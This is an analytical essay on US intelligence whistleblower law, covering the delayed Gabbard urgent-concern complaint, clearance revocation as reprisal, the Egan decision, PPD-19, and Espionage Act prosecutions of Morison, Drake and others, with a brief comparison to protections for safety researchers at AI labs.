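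Because Johnson had not found the complaint credible, the employee could take it to the committees directly after obtaining the Director's instructions on security. The employee asked for the instructions on 6 June, and Johnson's counsel passed the request to ODNI the same day. The ICIG's office then repeated it at least monthly. ODNI sent the ICIG instructions on 2 February 2026, 241 days after the first request. The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard Whistleblower Hits Her With Ultimatum Over Secret Complaint* notes that the Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence that day.

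Fox made the complaint available that day to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate and the senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee. They had to return it after reading it and could not take notes.

### Competing accounts of the delay

Gabbard's office gave several explanations for the wait. Coleman denied any delay but said the classified details had made the review much harder. ODNI's general counsel had told Fox in October that the complexity of the classification contributed to the wait. Gabbard told Fox in December that she had not known about the request and promised to provide instructions as soon as practicable. In February 2026 her general counsel, Jack Dever, blamed the employee for putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form and argued that the law set no timetable for the instructions.

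Whistleblower Aid replied that the investigators had asked for the classified evidence and specified where and how to submit it. Its lawyers concluded that Gabbard was deliberately obstructing the complaint. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, told reporters that the law required the complaint to reach Congress within 21 days. He said the delay was an attempt to "bury" it (Klepper, 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*).

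Warner reached his deadline by adding the ICIG's 14 days to the Director's seven, but the seven days apply when the ICIG finds a complaint credible. Johnson had not found this one credible, and Dever was right that the Act sets no deadline for the Director's instructions. Coleman's defence was also only partly accurate. She cited the ICIG's finding that the allegations did not appear credible, but Johnson had made that finding about only one of them.

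The material's sensitivity did make the complaint hard to share with Congress. Fox wrote that the intelligence report behind it was the most sensitive his office had received in an urgent concern case, and that the agency responsible would normally limit it to oral briefings for the Gang of Eight. But he also recalled a 2020 complaint so sensitive that it had to be delivered to Congress by hand, so a method for such cases already existed. According to The Debrief, former intelligence officials told NBC News that agencies can sometimes resolve such security concerns within weeks or less.

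Gabbard's claim of ignorance is also hard to reconcile with the claim that her office spent those months on a careful review. Both could be true if her lawyers reviewed the complaint without telling her. The instructions arrived on the day of the newspaper report, which suggests that publicity ended the wait, although Gabbard had already promised them in December.

### The missing instructions

The instructions of 2 February went to the ICIG so that he could deliver the complaint. The employee, who wanted to meet the committees in person, received none. Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026), sent the next day, gave Gabbard until 6 February to send the employee instructions. If she didn't, the lawyers would give the committees an unclassified briefing.

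Dever answered that ODNI had met its obligations through the delivery to the Gang of Eight, and that the employee could tell Congress only that a complaint existed. Whistleblower Aid replied on 11 February that Dever had confused the right to tell committee members that a complaint exists with the separate right to submit the complaint itself to "either or both" committees.

The wording favours Whistleblower Aid. Only four of the Gang of Eight lead the intelligence committees, and a redacted copy that Fox showed to eight people is not the employee's own submission. Dever's best argument would be that the Director may set "appropriate security practices", which could include a limit on who hears the most sensitive details. But that argument would support giving the employee restrictive instructions, and the employee received none.

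The employee still had none on 24 February, when Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to Gabbard. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reproduces the letter. Members of the Gang of Eight had asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, and ODNI had refused to supply an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege", the President's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential. Warner and Himes asked whether Trump himself had asserted the privilege, when, and on what basis. Congress had left open in 1998 what would happen if a President objected to a disclosure. This was such an objection, although it concerned the evidence rather than the complaint.

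The committees' Republican chairmen, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Rick Crawford, had already rejected the complaint. Cotton agreed with Johnson's finding that it was not credible and saw it as an attempt by Trump's critics to undermine policies they disliked. Andrew Bakaj, the employee's lawyer, doubted that anyone could fairly reach that conclusion from such a heavily redacted copy. The chairmen judged the allegations without hearing from the employee, though they may have been right.

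### Why sole authority did not prevent the delay

The 2022 amendment had limits, but it kept a disagreement over the definition of an urgent concern from stopping this complaint. Fox wrote that he would probably not have found the complaint to be an urgent concern, The Republic reports, but he treated Johnson's decision as binding. In 2019, a disagreement about the definition had been enough to stop a complaint.

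But the amendment covers only that one decision. The Gabbard complaint stopped at the next step, where the employee needs instructions from the Director. Congress had set no deadline for this step, which applies even when the Director is the person accused. DeVine finds a rule on agency heads' conflicts of interest in the statutes for other inspectors general but not in the ICIG's.

The available ways of applying pressure did not work quickly either. Whistleblower Aid asked for the instructions in a November 2025 letter that listed both committees as recipients, but ODNI sent nothing for another ten weeks. Whistleblower Aid later threatened to sue, but the Act bars judicial review of actions under the procedure, so the group would probably have had to argue that a failure to act is not an action. The ICIG could also have reported the disagreement to the committees, as Atkinson did two weeks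 after sending Maguire the Ukraine complaint, but the efforts that Fox described were mostly requests to the Director's office.

### How many complaints reach Congress

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Intelligence Community Inspector General received seven urgent concern complaints and sent none of them to the Director or the committees. The inspector general's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes six of the seven.

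| Allegation | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employee told a subordinate to collect intelligence on Americans | Not an urgent concern | No collection took place, witnesses contradicted the complainant and no records supported the account |
| Employees of an intelligence agency abused their authority | Not an urgent concern | The complainant lacked first-hand knowledge of the officials' intent and had no supporting documents or witnesses |
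| An agency mishandled a discrimination complaint | Not an urgent concern | It was an individual employment grievance |
| A contractor sold products based on top secret information to foreign militaries | Ineligible | The complainant's employer was not covered |
| An officer wrongly refused a review of a reprisal claim | Ineligible | The complainant lacked standing |
| An employee misused intelligence functions | Withdrawn | The complainant no longer intended to report to Congress |
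| Not published | Open | None yet |

Some of these outcomes look routine. The Act was never meant to cover employment grievances, and the ICIG referred the allegation about the contractor to the Defense Department's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies.

The rejections in the first two rows are more troubling because the reasons are largely about evidence. Under its procedure, the ICIG first decides whether a complaint meets the definition of urgent concern and then whether it appears credible. If a complaint meets the definition but the ICIG does not find it credible, the Act still lets the employee approach the committees. A complaint that fails the definition goes no further under the Act. If the ICIG counts weak evidence against the definition, the employee therefore loses the right to approach the committees.

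Johnson had separated the two questions in 2025 by asking whether the allegations would qualify if they were true. An order to spy on Americans in breach of an executive order would probably have passed that test, although the ICIG also thought the alleged order might have been only a discussion. Since 2022, nobody else in the executive branch has been able to correct an ICIG who reads the definition too narrowly.

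Seven complaints are too few to estimate how often the ICIG rejects a sound one. The office's hotline received 318 complaints of all kinds in those six months, up from 116 in the same period three years earlier, so people have not stopped reporting. But 101 of the 318 came from members of the public and 111 from ODNI, compared with 17 from the NSA and 14 from the CIA, so the total is weak evidence of whether staff at the large agencies trust the ICIG.

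The ICIG also reported substantive delays in obtaining information from the agencies. The office is legally entitled to direct access, but it has no technical access to most records outside ODNI. It must often request them from parts of an agency that may be close to the people under investigation, or even led by them. The ICIG warned that such delays could affect urgent concern cases, in which it has only 14 days to make a finding.

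### The removal of inspectors general

The 2022 amendment made the procedure depend more on an official whom the President can remove. Before doing so, the President must give the intelligence committees 30 days' written notice with reasons. On 3 April 2020, two months after his acquittal, Trump notified Congress that he was removing Atkinson, saying he no longer had full confidence in him. Atkinson went on leave at once, so the notice period did not keep him at work. The next day, Trump told reporters that Atkinson had done a terrible job with the Ukraine complaint.

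In December 2022 Congress began to require a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for dismissing inspectors general across the government. In January 2025 Trump nevertheless dismissed about 17 of them without the required notice, including the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office handles urgent concern complaints from NSA staff. That September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the officials.

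Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). His administration had also put a hold on funding for the council that supported Atkinson in 2019. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz, 2026) links the firings, cancelled reports and deleted web pages to a decline in oversight. Lawmakers from both parties predicted that the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025).

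Pressure on inspectors general has continued. *The Peace Corps Reportedly Didn't Like Its Watchdog's Sexual Assault Report* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the forced resignation of the Peace Corps inspector general, Joaquin Ferrao. Greenblatt is not a neutral witness, because he worked with Ferrao for years and lost his own post as an inspector general in the dismissals of January 2025.

The evidence on the ICIG's independence is mixed. Fox, whom Trump nominated, kept asking for the instructions in the Gabbard case and upheld a finding he disagreed with, as an independent inspector general should. But he takes a narrower view of urgent concern than Johnson did. There is no proof that any inspector general has rejected a sound complaint to keep their job, and such a motive would be hard to detect. Still, an ICIG who receives a complaint about the President knows what happened to Atkinson, and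 can now end the statutory procedure by deciding that the complaint is not an urgent concern.

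## Protection against dismissal and loss of clearance

The analyst who reports the jamming device still works for the managers she reported. The law forbids them to dismiss her for reporting it, but they can ask the NSA's security office to reconsider her clearance. If the office revokes it, she can no longer open the files she needs for her job, and the NSA can dismiss her because she does not qualify for the post, without citing her letter to the inspector general.

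Zaid (2006), a lawyer who had handled several dozen clearance cases, explained in his testimony *National Security Whistleblowers in the post-9/11 Era* why taking away a clearance works so well as a reprisal. Employees who lose their clearance lose any federal job that requires one, and many intelligence officers can then no longer work in their field. Security rules are so numerous that staff break some of them in ordinary work, so a hostile manager can usually find a genuine lapse to report. Employees cannot defend themselves by showing that the manager wanted revenge, because the security office considers only whether the allegation is accurate. Zaid had seen agencies use clearance decisions in place of personnel actions that an employee could have challenged more easily. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal, but better evidence was hard to get because only two departments published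 their clearance decisions.

A 1995 executive order lets the employee appeal within her agency to a panel with at least two members from outside the security field. It also gives her the right to written reasons, the documents behind them, and a lawyer at her own expense. But the agency can withhold any of these protections by certifying that providing it would reveal classified information and so damage national security, and the certification is conclusive.

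### The Egan decision

The Supreme Court's leading case on clearances, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), did not involve a whistleblower. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington State that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, his failure to list two earlier gun convictions on his application, and past drinking problems. The base had no job he could do without a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Board could review whether the Navy had been right to refuse the clearance.

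In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a security clearance. The Board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, and whether it could have moved Egan to a less sensitive post. The majority reasoned partly that the Constitution gives the President, as commander in chief, control over access to national security secrets, and that nobody has a right to a clearance (opinion reproduced on FindLaw).

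The majority also had a practical reason. A clearance decision predicts what someone might do under pressure, and it can depend on facts that are not their fault, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. Agencies grant a clearance only when doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, so doubtful cases should end in denial. But the Board asks whether the evidence shows that the agency's case is more likely than not to be true. Under that test, some doubtful clearance cases would have been decided in the employee's favour.

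*Egan* concerned review by the Board, but Zaid told Congress that federal courts had since repeatedly refused to examine the merits of clearance decisions too. Courts will hear claims that an agency broke its own procedures or violated the Constitution, although Zaid thought constitutional violations virtually impossible to prove. Congress could give courts the task of reviewing the merits, since the Court in *Egan* described judges as reluctant to intervene in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". When Congress protected intelligence whistleblowers, it gave the task to inspectors general.

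### The directive of 2012

President Obama issued the first specific ban on reprisal in the White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), known as Presidential Policy Directive 19 or PPD-19. It prohibits ordinary reprisals for a protected disclosure, such as dismissal, demotion or an order to undergo psychiatric testing, and any action against an employee's clearance because of one. The ban on ordinary reprisals covers the intelligence agencies except the FBI, and the ban on clearance actions covers the whole executive branch.

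An employee who suspects reprisal takes the claim to her agency's inspector general, who determines whether the action broke the directive. For the standard of proof in dismissals and demotions, the directive tells agencies to follow the rules for other federal employees as far as possible. Under those rules, an agency has a defence if it can show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The ban on reprisal does not cover a dismissal that an agency head personally makes under certain national security powers, if the agency head finds that the ordinary procedures would endanger national security and promptly notifies the inspector general.

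If the inspector general finds reprisal, they can recommend reinstatement, back pay, legal costs, damages and reconsideration of the clearance. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation but may reject it.

An employee who has been through this process can ask the ICIG for an external review by three inspectors general, none of them from the office that first handled the case. The ICIG decides whether to convene a panel. The panel has 180 days to reach a conclusion, and the agency head then has 90 days to report what action they took. Again, the panel can only make recommendations. Perry saw this as a central weakness, along with the first investigation taking place inside the agency accused of reprisal. Any later president could also revoke the directive, and under its final clause it creates no right enforceable in court.

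### The Act of 2014 and the extension to contractors

Congress put much of the directive into law in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2014, which treats dismissal and loss of clearance separately. For dismissals and other personnel actions, the Act banned reprisal and extended protection to disclosures made to the intelligence committees and their members. But it left enforcement to the President, so a dismissed employee still depended on the directive's procedure, with the same defence and non-binding recommendations.

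An employee who loses her clearance has 90 days to appeal within the agency, and since 2022 she can file late if she has good evidence of why she missed the deadline. The inspector general then has 180 days to investigate whether her protected disclosure contributed to the decision and to report the findings. Even if it did, the agency wins if it shows that it would more likely than not have taken the same action without the disclosure, which is an easier standard to meet than clear and convincing evidence. In weighing that defence, the inspector general must give the "utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the security threat.

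Suppose the analyst once left a classified notebook in an unlocked drawer overnight. Her managers ignored it at the time but reported it a week after she wrote to the inspector general, so she can show that her disclosure contributed to the revocation. The NSA can still win by showing that it would probably have revoked her clearance once its security office knew about the notebook, and it gets the benefit of the doubt on how dangerous the lapse was.

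If she succeeds, the remedy is stronger than under the directive because the agency head "shall" take corrective action, which can include up to $300,000 in compensatory damages. If she fails, she has 60 days to appeal externally. DeVine notes that the Act allows neither judicial review nor a private lawsuit.

Two gaps in the clearance rules could hurt her more than the standard of proof. The U.S. Code allows no appeal against a suspension of up to a year while the agency investigates, and the agency head or a designee can extend that period by certifying that this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security. The ban on reprisal still applies to the suspension, but she cannot invoke it through the appeal procedure. Suppose the NSA suspends her for a year and then revokes her clearance. If the inspector general, the panel and the agency head each take the full time that the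 Act and the directive allow, she will wait 815 days for an answer. That total excludes the time she needs to file and the time the ICIG takes to decide whether to convene a panel.

The other gap concerns reports to Congress. An employee who writes directly to a member of an intelligence committee is protected against dismissal, but the list of disclosures that protect her clearance covers reports to Congress only if they follow the ICWPA's steps. Congress added that nothing in the list authorises action against an employee who lawfully informs it. That is weaker than banning such action, and she would again have to argue over what "lawfully" means.

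Neither the directive nor the 2014 Act gave contractors' staff, such as Edward Snowden, the same protection against dismissal. A policy of the Director of National Intelligence extended the clearance protections to them. In January 2018 Congress banned both dismissal and loss of clearance as reprisals against contractors' staff. The President enforces the ban on dismissal, as he does for government employees, and contractors' staff may also ask for review by an external panel.

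Proving a claim is harder for contractors because two organisations are involved. In a case that the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) closed between October 2025 and March 2026, a contractor working for ODNI alleged that two ODNI employees had cut off the contractor's access to ODNI computer systems and recommended that the contracting company stop employing the contractor on the work. The ICIG did not substantiate the claim.

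### How reprisal claims have fared

The fullest figures on reprisal claims come from a review that the ICIG's office never finished. The Daily Beast's *US Intelligence Shut Downs Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation* (2018) reports that six inspectors examined how six agencies handled these claims from 2010 to 2016. The agencies' inspectors general had received 190 allegations and investigated 61. They ruled 57 of those unsubstantiated and found for the whistleblower once, in a Defense Intelligence Agency case that took 742 days. One complaint from 2010 still had no ruling.

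| Agency | Allegations received | Investigated |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 62 | 13 |
| NSA | 56 | 12 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 50 | 19 |
| The other three agencies combined | 22 | 17 |
| Total | 190 | 61 |

Only one person succeeded, but that does not prove that the agencies punished the other 189. Some employees call any bad appraisal a reprisal, and the CIA sent 21 of its cases to other offices, mostly the one that handles discrimination complaints. The count also begins more than two years before the directive. The 129 allegations that nobody investigated are the hardest to explain innocently. The three agencies with the most complaints investigated about a quarter of them, while the other three investigated about three quarters.

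The inspectors also found reasons to distrust the investigations that did take place. Some offices were unsure what standard of proof applied, and most of their manuals covered reprisal only superficially. The offices were judged mainly on how much money they saved the government, and a successful reprisal claim could cost the government back pay and legal fees.

In April 2017 Wayne Stone, the acting ICIG, stopped the review after learning that one of the six inspectors was suing the CIA over an alleged reprisal. The inspector, who used the pseudonym James Pars, had not told his superiors about the suit. The suit was a serious conflict of interest, and it gives some reason to discount the team's harsher conclusions, including a memo that Pars reportedly wrote. It matters much less for the case counts, which the agencies' own records could confirm. Rob Johnson, a former deputy ICIG, made the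 same point and broadly confirmed the findings. According to a record of the review's first meeting, the ICIG's general counsel had pushed in the other direction, urging the team to work quickly and reach a positive conclusion.

Pars's claim shows how delay can block external review. He filed it in April 2015, and the CIA's inspector general had not ruled when his lawsuit was docketed in December 2016. Under the U.S. Code, only someone who has exhausted the agency's process or received a decision on a clearance appeal can go to the panel. Pars had no ruling to appeal, and the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss his lawsuit, arguing that the directive creates no enforceable rights.

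More recent figures cover few cases but are not encouraging. The Intelligence Community Inspector General closed six of its own reprisal investigations in the six months to March 2026. It found five claims unsubstantiated and partly substantiated the sixth, in which an employee alleged unpaid work and two refused promotions. Four of the six have 2023 case numbers, so they probably took at least two years.

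In the same period the office received five new requests for an external panel, closed three and had 28 still under evaluation. Its one open panel was waiting for its members. At three closures every six months, the 28 requests would take more than four and a half years to clear. The ICIG moved the work to his legal office in February 2026 to speed it up, so the pace may improve.

### The finding against George Ellard

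The first external panel reviewed a complaint against George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general. An NSA employee who had reported wasteful spending on a conference later applied for a job in Ellard's office, was turned down, and alleged that Ellard was retaliating. The Defense Department's inspector general could not substantiate the claim. The panel, made up of the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Treasury and the CIA, overturned that result, according to the Project On Government Oversight's report *NSA Watchdog Removed for Whistleblower Retaliation*.

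The panel reached its finding in May 2016 and recommended Ellard's dismissal. Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, agreed and moved to dismiss him. Ellard went on administrative leave and appealed to the Secretary of Defense. The whistleblower, quoted in Government Executive's *Why the NSA Inspector General Lost His Job (and Wants It Back)* (2016), called the directive's process "critical to my success personally and professionally" and said that the NSA was discussing how to make up for the harm.

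The appeal then reversed the finding against Ellard. According to his lawyer, quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *The Curious Case Of Ex-NSA Inspector General George Ellard* (2017), the office of an Assistant Secretary of Defense concluded that Ellard had played no part in the hiring decision and that the panel's evidence of hostility was circumstantial and speculative. Ellard remained an NSA employee and taught at the National War College.

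Neither the panel's report nor the decision that rejected it is public, so outsiders cannot tell which was right. But three experienced inspectors general from outside the Defense Department had studied the evidence, and one official inside it could set their conclusion aside. The case seems to have changed how people in their position felt about the directive. Irvin McCullough of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, told The Daily Beast that inspectors general had expected the first person caught to be a manager and disliked that it was one of their own.

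### Should judges review clearance decisions?

There are good reasons to be cautious about letting a court decide who is trustworthy. The agencies' best argument is that wrongly restoring a clearance can do more harm than wrongly revoking one. A wrong revocation harms one employee, whom the government can compensate, but a wrong restoration may let a spy back into the files, and nobody can recover what that person takes. Security officers also see patterns across many cases that a judge would not, and explaining a suspicion in court could alert a foreign intelligence service to what the agency knows.

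Justice Byron White argued in his *Egan* dissent that nothing in Egan's file appeared to be secret, and that when a case did involve secrets, the Board could examine them in private, as courts already did. He noted that courts had reviewed clearance denials before 1988 without any documented harm to national security, and that the Board routinely judged loyalty and trustworthiness in other dismissals. He warned that the majority's rule left an employee with no right to a hearing on whether the allegations against him were false.

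Gilchrist (2017) argues that most clearance disputes are claims of discrimination or retaliation, which federal judges are competent to decide, and have little in common with battlefield decisions. The argument is persuasive when the dispute is about motive. If an agency revoked one employee's clearance for leaving a drawer unlocked but ignored the same lapse by five colleagues who had not complained, a judge could notice the difference in treatment without knowing much about espionage.

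This argument is less persuasive when the lapse is serious. If the analyst had taken a notebook home and lost it, a judge deciding whether the NSA would have revoked her clearance anyway would have to estimate how much risk she posed, and *Egan* reserved that prediction for the agency. Congress could avoid some of the difficulty by letting judges award back pay and damages for a proven reprisal without ordering the agency to restore access. The employee would be compensated but would still lose her career in intelligence.

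### The same lever in a company

An AI lab has no clearances to revoke, but it can remove an employee's access to model weights, code or internal messages within minutes. A safety researcher who cannot run tests on an unreleased model can do little of her job, and a manager can have much the same effect by moving her to a project where she sees nothing worrying. Either step can be legitimate, since a lab that suspects someone of leaking has to limit what they can take while it investigates. But as with a suspended clearance, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the step is a precaution or a punishment.

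*Egan* does not protect a lab from judicial review. If a statute bans the reprisal, a judge can examine why the lab cut off access, without giving the lab the deference that courts give the President on national security. Losing access at one lab doesn't prevent a researcher from working at another, although a reputation for leaking might.

The larger threat may be financial. Labs pay staff partly in equity that vests, meaning employees earn it in stages by staying. OpenAI once used exit agreements that threatened even vested equity. If a lab grants a researcher shares worth $1.2 million, vesting monthly over four years, and dismisses her after 18 months, she loses $750,000 in unvested shares. Lawmakers have proposed reinstatement and back pay for AI staff, but these would make up for the loss only if they restored the shares as well as the salary.

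## Disclosures to the press and prosecution

An intelligence employee who gives classified information to the press has no protection against reprisal and may also face prison. Prosecutors usually rely on the Espionage Act of 1917, which has no exception for the press or for disclosures that expose wrongdoing.

### What prosecutors must prove

Section 793 of the federal criminal code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, applies whether or not the defendant had lawful access to the secret. If the analyst who found the jamming device gave her page to a reporter, prosecutors would have to prove that the page related to the national defense, that she willfully passed it on, and that the reporter was not entitled to receive it.

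Judges have narrowed these broad terms. A document relates to the national defence only if the government has kept it closely held and its disclosure could damage the United States or help an enemy. People act willfully if they know that what they are doing is illegal. Courts use the classification rules to decide who is entitled to documents, so a reporter without a clearance is not entitled to classified ones.

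The section also punishes people who keep defence documents without permission, even if they never disclose them. The maximum sentence is ten years, the same as for giving the documents to a newspaper. Investigators who can't prove what a suspect told a reporter may therefore still have a case if they find such documents at the suspect's home.

Section 798, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* (2018), covers communications-intelligence secrets, codes, and the devices that agencies use to intercept messages. Prosecutors must prove that the information was classified and that the defendant acted knowingly and willfully, but not that the disclosure could do any damage. The analyst's lawyer could argue under section 793 that nobody could harm the country by learning that a device disrupts ambulance radios, but that argument would be no defence under section 798. Section 798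 exempts information that a congressional committee lawfully demands.

### The Morison case

Samuel Loring Morison analysed foreign ships at a naval intelligence centre in Maryland. With the Navy's approval, he also did paid work for Jane's, a British publisher of reference books on the world's navies. In July 1984, while seeking a full-time job there, he took three secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier from a colleague's desk. He cut off the secrecy markings and posted the pictures to the editor of *Jane's Defence Weekly*, which published them. A jury convicted him of theft and of breaking section 793, and he received a two-year sentence.

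In *United States v. Samuel Loring Morison* (1988), the Fourth Circuit upheld Morison's conviction, confirming that the Espionage Act's provisions cover leaks to the press. The government had previously brought only one case solely under these provisions against someone who was not a spy, and that case collapsed because of government misconduct.

Morison argued that Congress had meant to punish only "classic spying". The judges answered that a separate section already covered disclosure to foreign governments, while section 793 applied to disclosure to anyone "not entitled to receive" the material. He also invoked the First Amendment, but the main opinion held that it did not protect an intelligence employee who had signed a secrecy agreement and then stolen secret files.

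The other two judges took the First Amendment argument more seriously. Judge Harvie Wilkinson agreed with the result but wrote that the public's interest in informed debate does not vanish when the government invokes national security. Judge Dickson Phillips shared that concern. News organisations had warned that the ruling would let prosecutors pursue people who exposed corruption and waste. Wilkinson thought such prosecutions would be "a rare and unrealistic prospect" because charging someone who had exposed an administration's failures would cause a political firestorm.

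### Why a good motive is no defence

In a ruling before Morison's trial, the district judge wrote that proof of "the most laudable motives" was irrelevant under the statute. He did not tell the jury this, but he struck out testimony that Morison was a patriot, and the appeal judges approved that decision.

The reasoning depends on the word "willfully", which concerns whether defendants knew they were breaking the law, whatever their reasons. An employee who gives a reporter a secret document because she believes the public must see it usually knows that this is illegal. Her motive does not remove any of the elements that prosecutors must prove, though a judge can consider it at sentencing.

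Morison's case is a poor test of whether this is fair, and Thomas Drake's is a better one. Morison said he wanted to alert the public to Soviet naval expansion, but he was looking for a job with the recipient, and the appeal judges concluded that he had acted out of self-interest.

### Thomas Drake's complaint and prosecution

Drake joined the NSA as a senior executive in 2001, when the agency was choosing between two systems for sifting intercepted communications. ThinThread was a prototype that NSA staff had developed, and Trailblazer was a much larger project that relied on contractors. The Intercept (2017) reported that the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, rejected ThinThread because government lawyers doubted it would work on a global scale and feared it would collect too much American data. Drake believed the NSA was wasting money on Trailblazer and spying illegally on Americans.

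Drake first raised his concerns with senior NSA officials, then with staff and members of Congress, according to The Intercept (2016). In September 2002 Diane Roark, a Republican staff member on the House Intelligence Committee, and several former NSA employees complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. Accounts of Drake's part differ. The Intercept reported that he joined the complaint but asked for anonymity because he still worked at the NSA, while the Washington Examiner's *Claim* attributes the complaint to Roark and former NSA officials.

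His part in the resulting audit is better documented. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* records that he gave the auditors test reports and emails. He said he visited their temporary office at NSA headquarters about 12 times in 18 months. The auditors said he helped them get information that the programmes' staff did not readily provide. Their December 2004 report supported many of his allegations of waste, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*, but it remained secret for years.

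Drake later contacted a reporter at the Baltimore Sun, which published a series of articles about the NSA in 2006. The agency's security staff identified him as a person of interest, and the FBI searched his home on 28 November 2007. He told agents that he had given the reporter unclassified material, including some marked "for official use only", and admitted that he might have passed on classified information. The NSA suspended his access to classified information and put him on leave. In April 2008 it moved to revoke his clearance and dismiss him, and he resigned two days later.

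In April 2010 a grand jury indicted Thomas Drake on ten felony counts. Five were under the Espionage Act, four were for false statements to the FBI and one was for obstructing justice. The Espionage Act counts accused him of keeping defence documents, not of giving them to a reporter. The Intercept wrongly described all ten counts as espionage charges.

The case collapsed in June 2011, days before the trial. The judge had ruled that the government's edited versions of some classified exhibits were inadequate, and prosecutors withdrew evidence rather than reveal more. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer, and prosecutors dropped all ten felony counts. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service, and called the government's treatment of him "unconscionable".

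Some of the secrecy markings were also in doubt. J. William Leonard, a former head of the office that oversees classification, filed a formal complaint that the NSA had wrongly classified one of the documents behind the indictment. The office's new head rejected the complaint, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed*. Because the two disagreed about whether the document should have been classified, its marking is weak evidence that Drake endangered anyone by keeping it.

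### Did the official complaint expose him?

Drake's lawyers complained of reprisal in December 2010, but the inspector general does not investigate claims by people facing prosecution, so the inquiry began only in March 2012. The investigators found that his disclosures to the auditors were protected, but they found no reprisal, because the officials who suspended his clearance and proposed his dismissal had not known about those disclosures and were responding to the FBI's investigation.

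The inquiry covered only events from November 2007 to April 2008. The investigators considered it impractical to examine his claim that managers had stripped him of responsibilities in 2004 and 2005, soon after he helped the auditors. His supporters objected that this left out most of a ten-year complaint, according to Common Dreams' *Sharp Criticism Follows Rejection of NSA Whistleblower's Retaliation Claim* (2015).

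John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Defense Department, made a more serious allegation in 2016. He said officials in the inspector general's office had given Drake's name to the Justice Department, withheld and perhaps destroyed evidence after the indictment, and lied about it to a judge. The office did lose records that might have helped Drake. Prosecutors told the court it had destroyed most of the paper documents about his cooperation under a standard policy. Drake's later lawyers said the destruction broke normal policy. The South China Morning Post reported that the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that handles whistleblower cases, found enough evidence to investigate.

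Government Executive (2018) reported that in September 2018 the Special Counsel, Henry Kerner, reviewed a long inquiry by the Justice Department's inspector general and rejected Crane's allegations that officials had destroyed evidence and lied about it. Crane is a valuable witness because he had worked in the office and had no earlier contact with Drake, but he had also lost his job there.

The claim that the inspector general's office named Drake to prosecutors matters most for future whistleblowers. The reprisal inquiry could not settle it by asking what NSA personnel officials knew, because a tip to prosecutors could have influenced the FBI's investigation without their knowledge. The newspaper articles may also have led investigators to Drake without the office's help. In July 2007, FBI agents searched the homes of Roark and three former NSA employees behind the complaint, but prosecutors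 charged none of them. Whatever led to the searches, they could deter others from making similar complaints.

### Manning, Snowden, Winner and Hale

Drake's case was part of a wider rise in leak prosecutions. In 2011 Smithsonian Magazine quoted Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer at the Government Accountability Project, as saying that the Obama administration had brought more such cases than all previous administrations combined. Her group represented Drake, so she was not a neutral source, but the increase was clear. Four of the best-known defendants differed widely in how much they disclosed and in what they did before disclosing it.

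| Person | What they disclosed | Recipient | Internal route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, Army analyst | Hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents, in 2010 | WikiLeaks | Open. Manning said a superior had dismissed one concern | 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence, and she left prison in 2017 |
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | Documents on NSA surveillance, in 2013 | Journalists | Open in law, but with weak protection for contractors. He and Congress dispute whether he tried it | Charged in 2013 and never tried. Lives in Russia |
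| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | One report on Russian hacking attempts against US election systems, in 2017 | The Intercept | Open. No known attempt | 63 months, after a guilty plea |
| Daniel Hale, former Air Force analyst and later a contractor | Documents on drone strikes | A reporter | Open. No known attempt | 45 months, after a guilty plea |

Winner received a longer sentence for disclosing one report than Hale did for disclosing more than a dozen documents, so the amount of material disclosed does not explain the difference. Neither case went to a jury. Defendants who can't use their motive as a defence have a strong reason to plead guilty, which helps explain why courts have rarely had to consider whether a disclosure served the public.

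Snowden and the House Intelligence Committee give incompatible accounts of his case. Snowden said he had Drake's treatment in mind when he decided to avoid official channels, and that colleagues and supervisors had warned him, "You're playing with fire." He told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials. The NSA said it had found only one relevant email, in which he asked its lawyers whether executive orders could override statutes.

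In a 2016 summary of its two-year review, the committee called Snowden a disgruntled employee and a "serial exaggerator and fabricator". It said he took 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to programmes that affected privacy, and reported no evidence that he had taken his concerns to any oversight official. It also noted that his mass downloading began two weeks after his managers reprimanded him, and said that existing law would have protected him if he had come forward.

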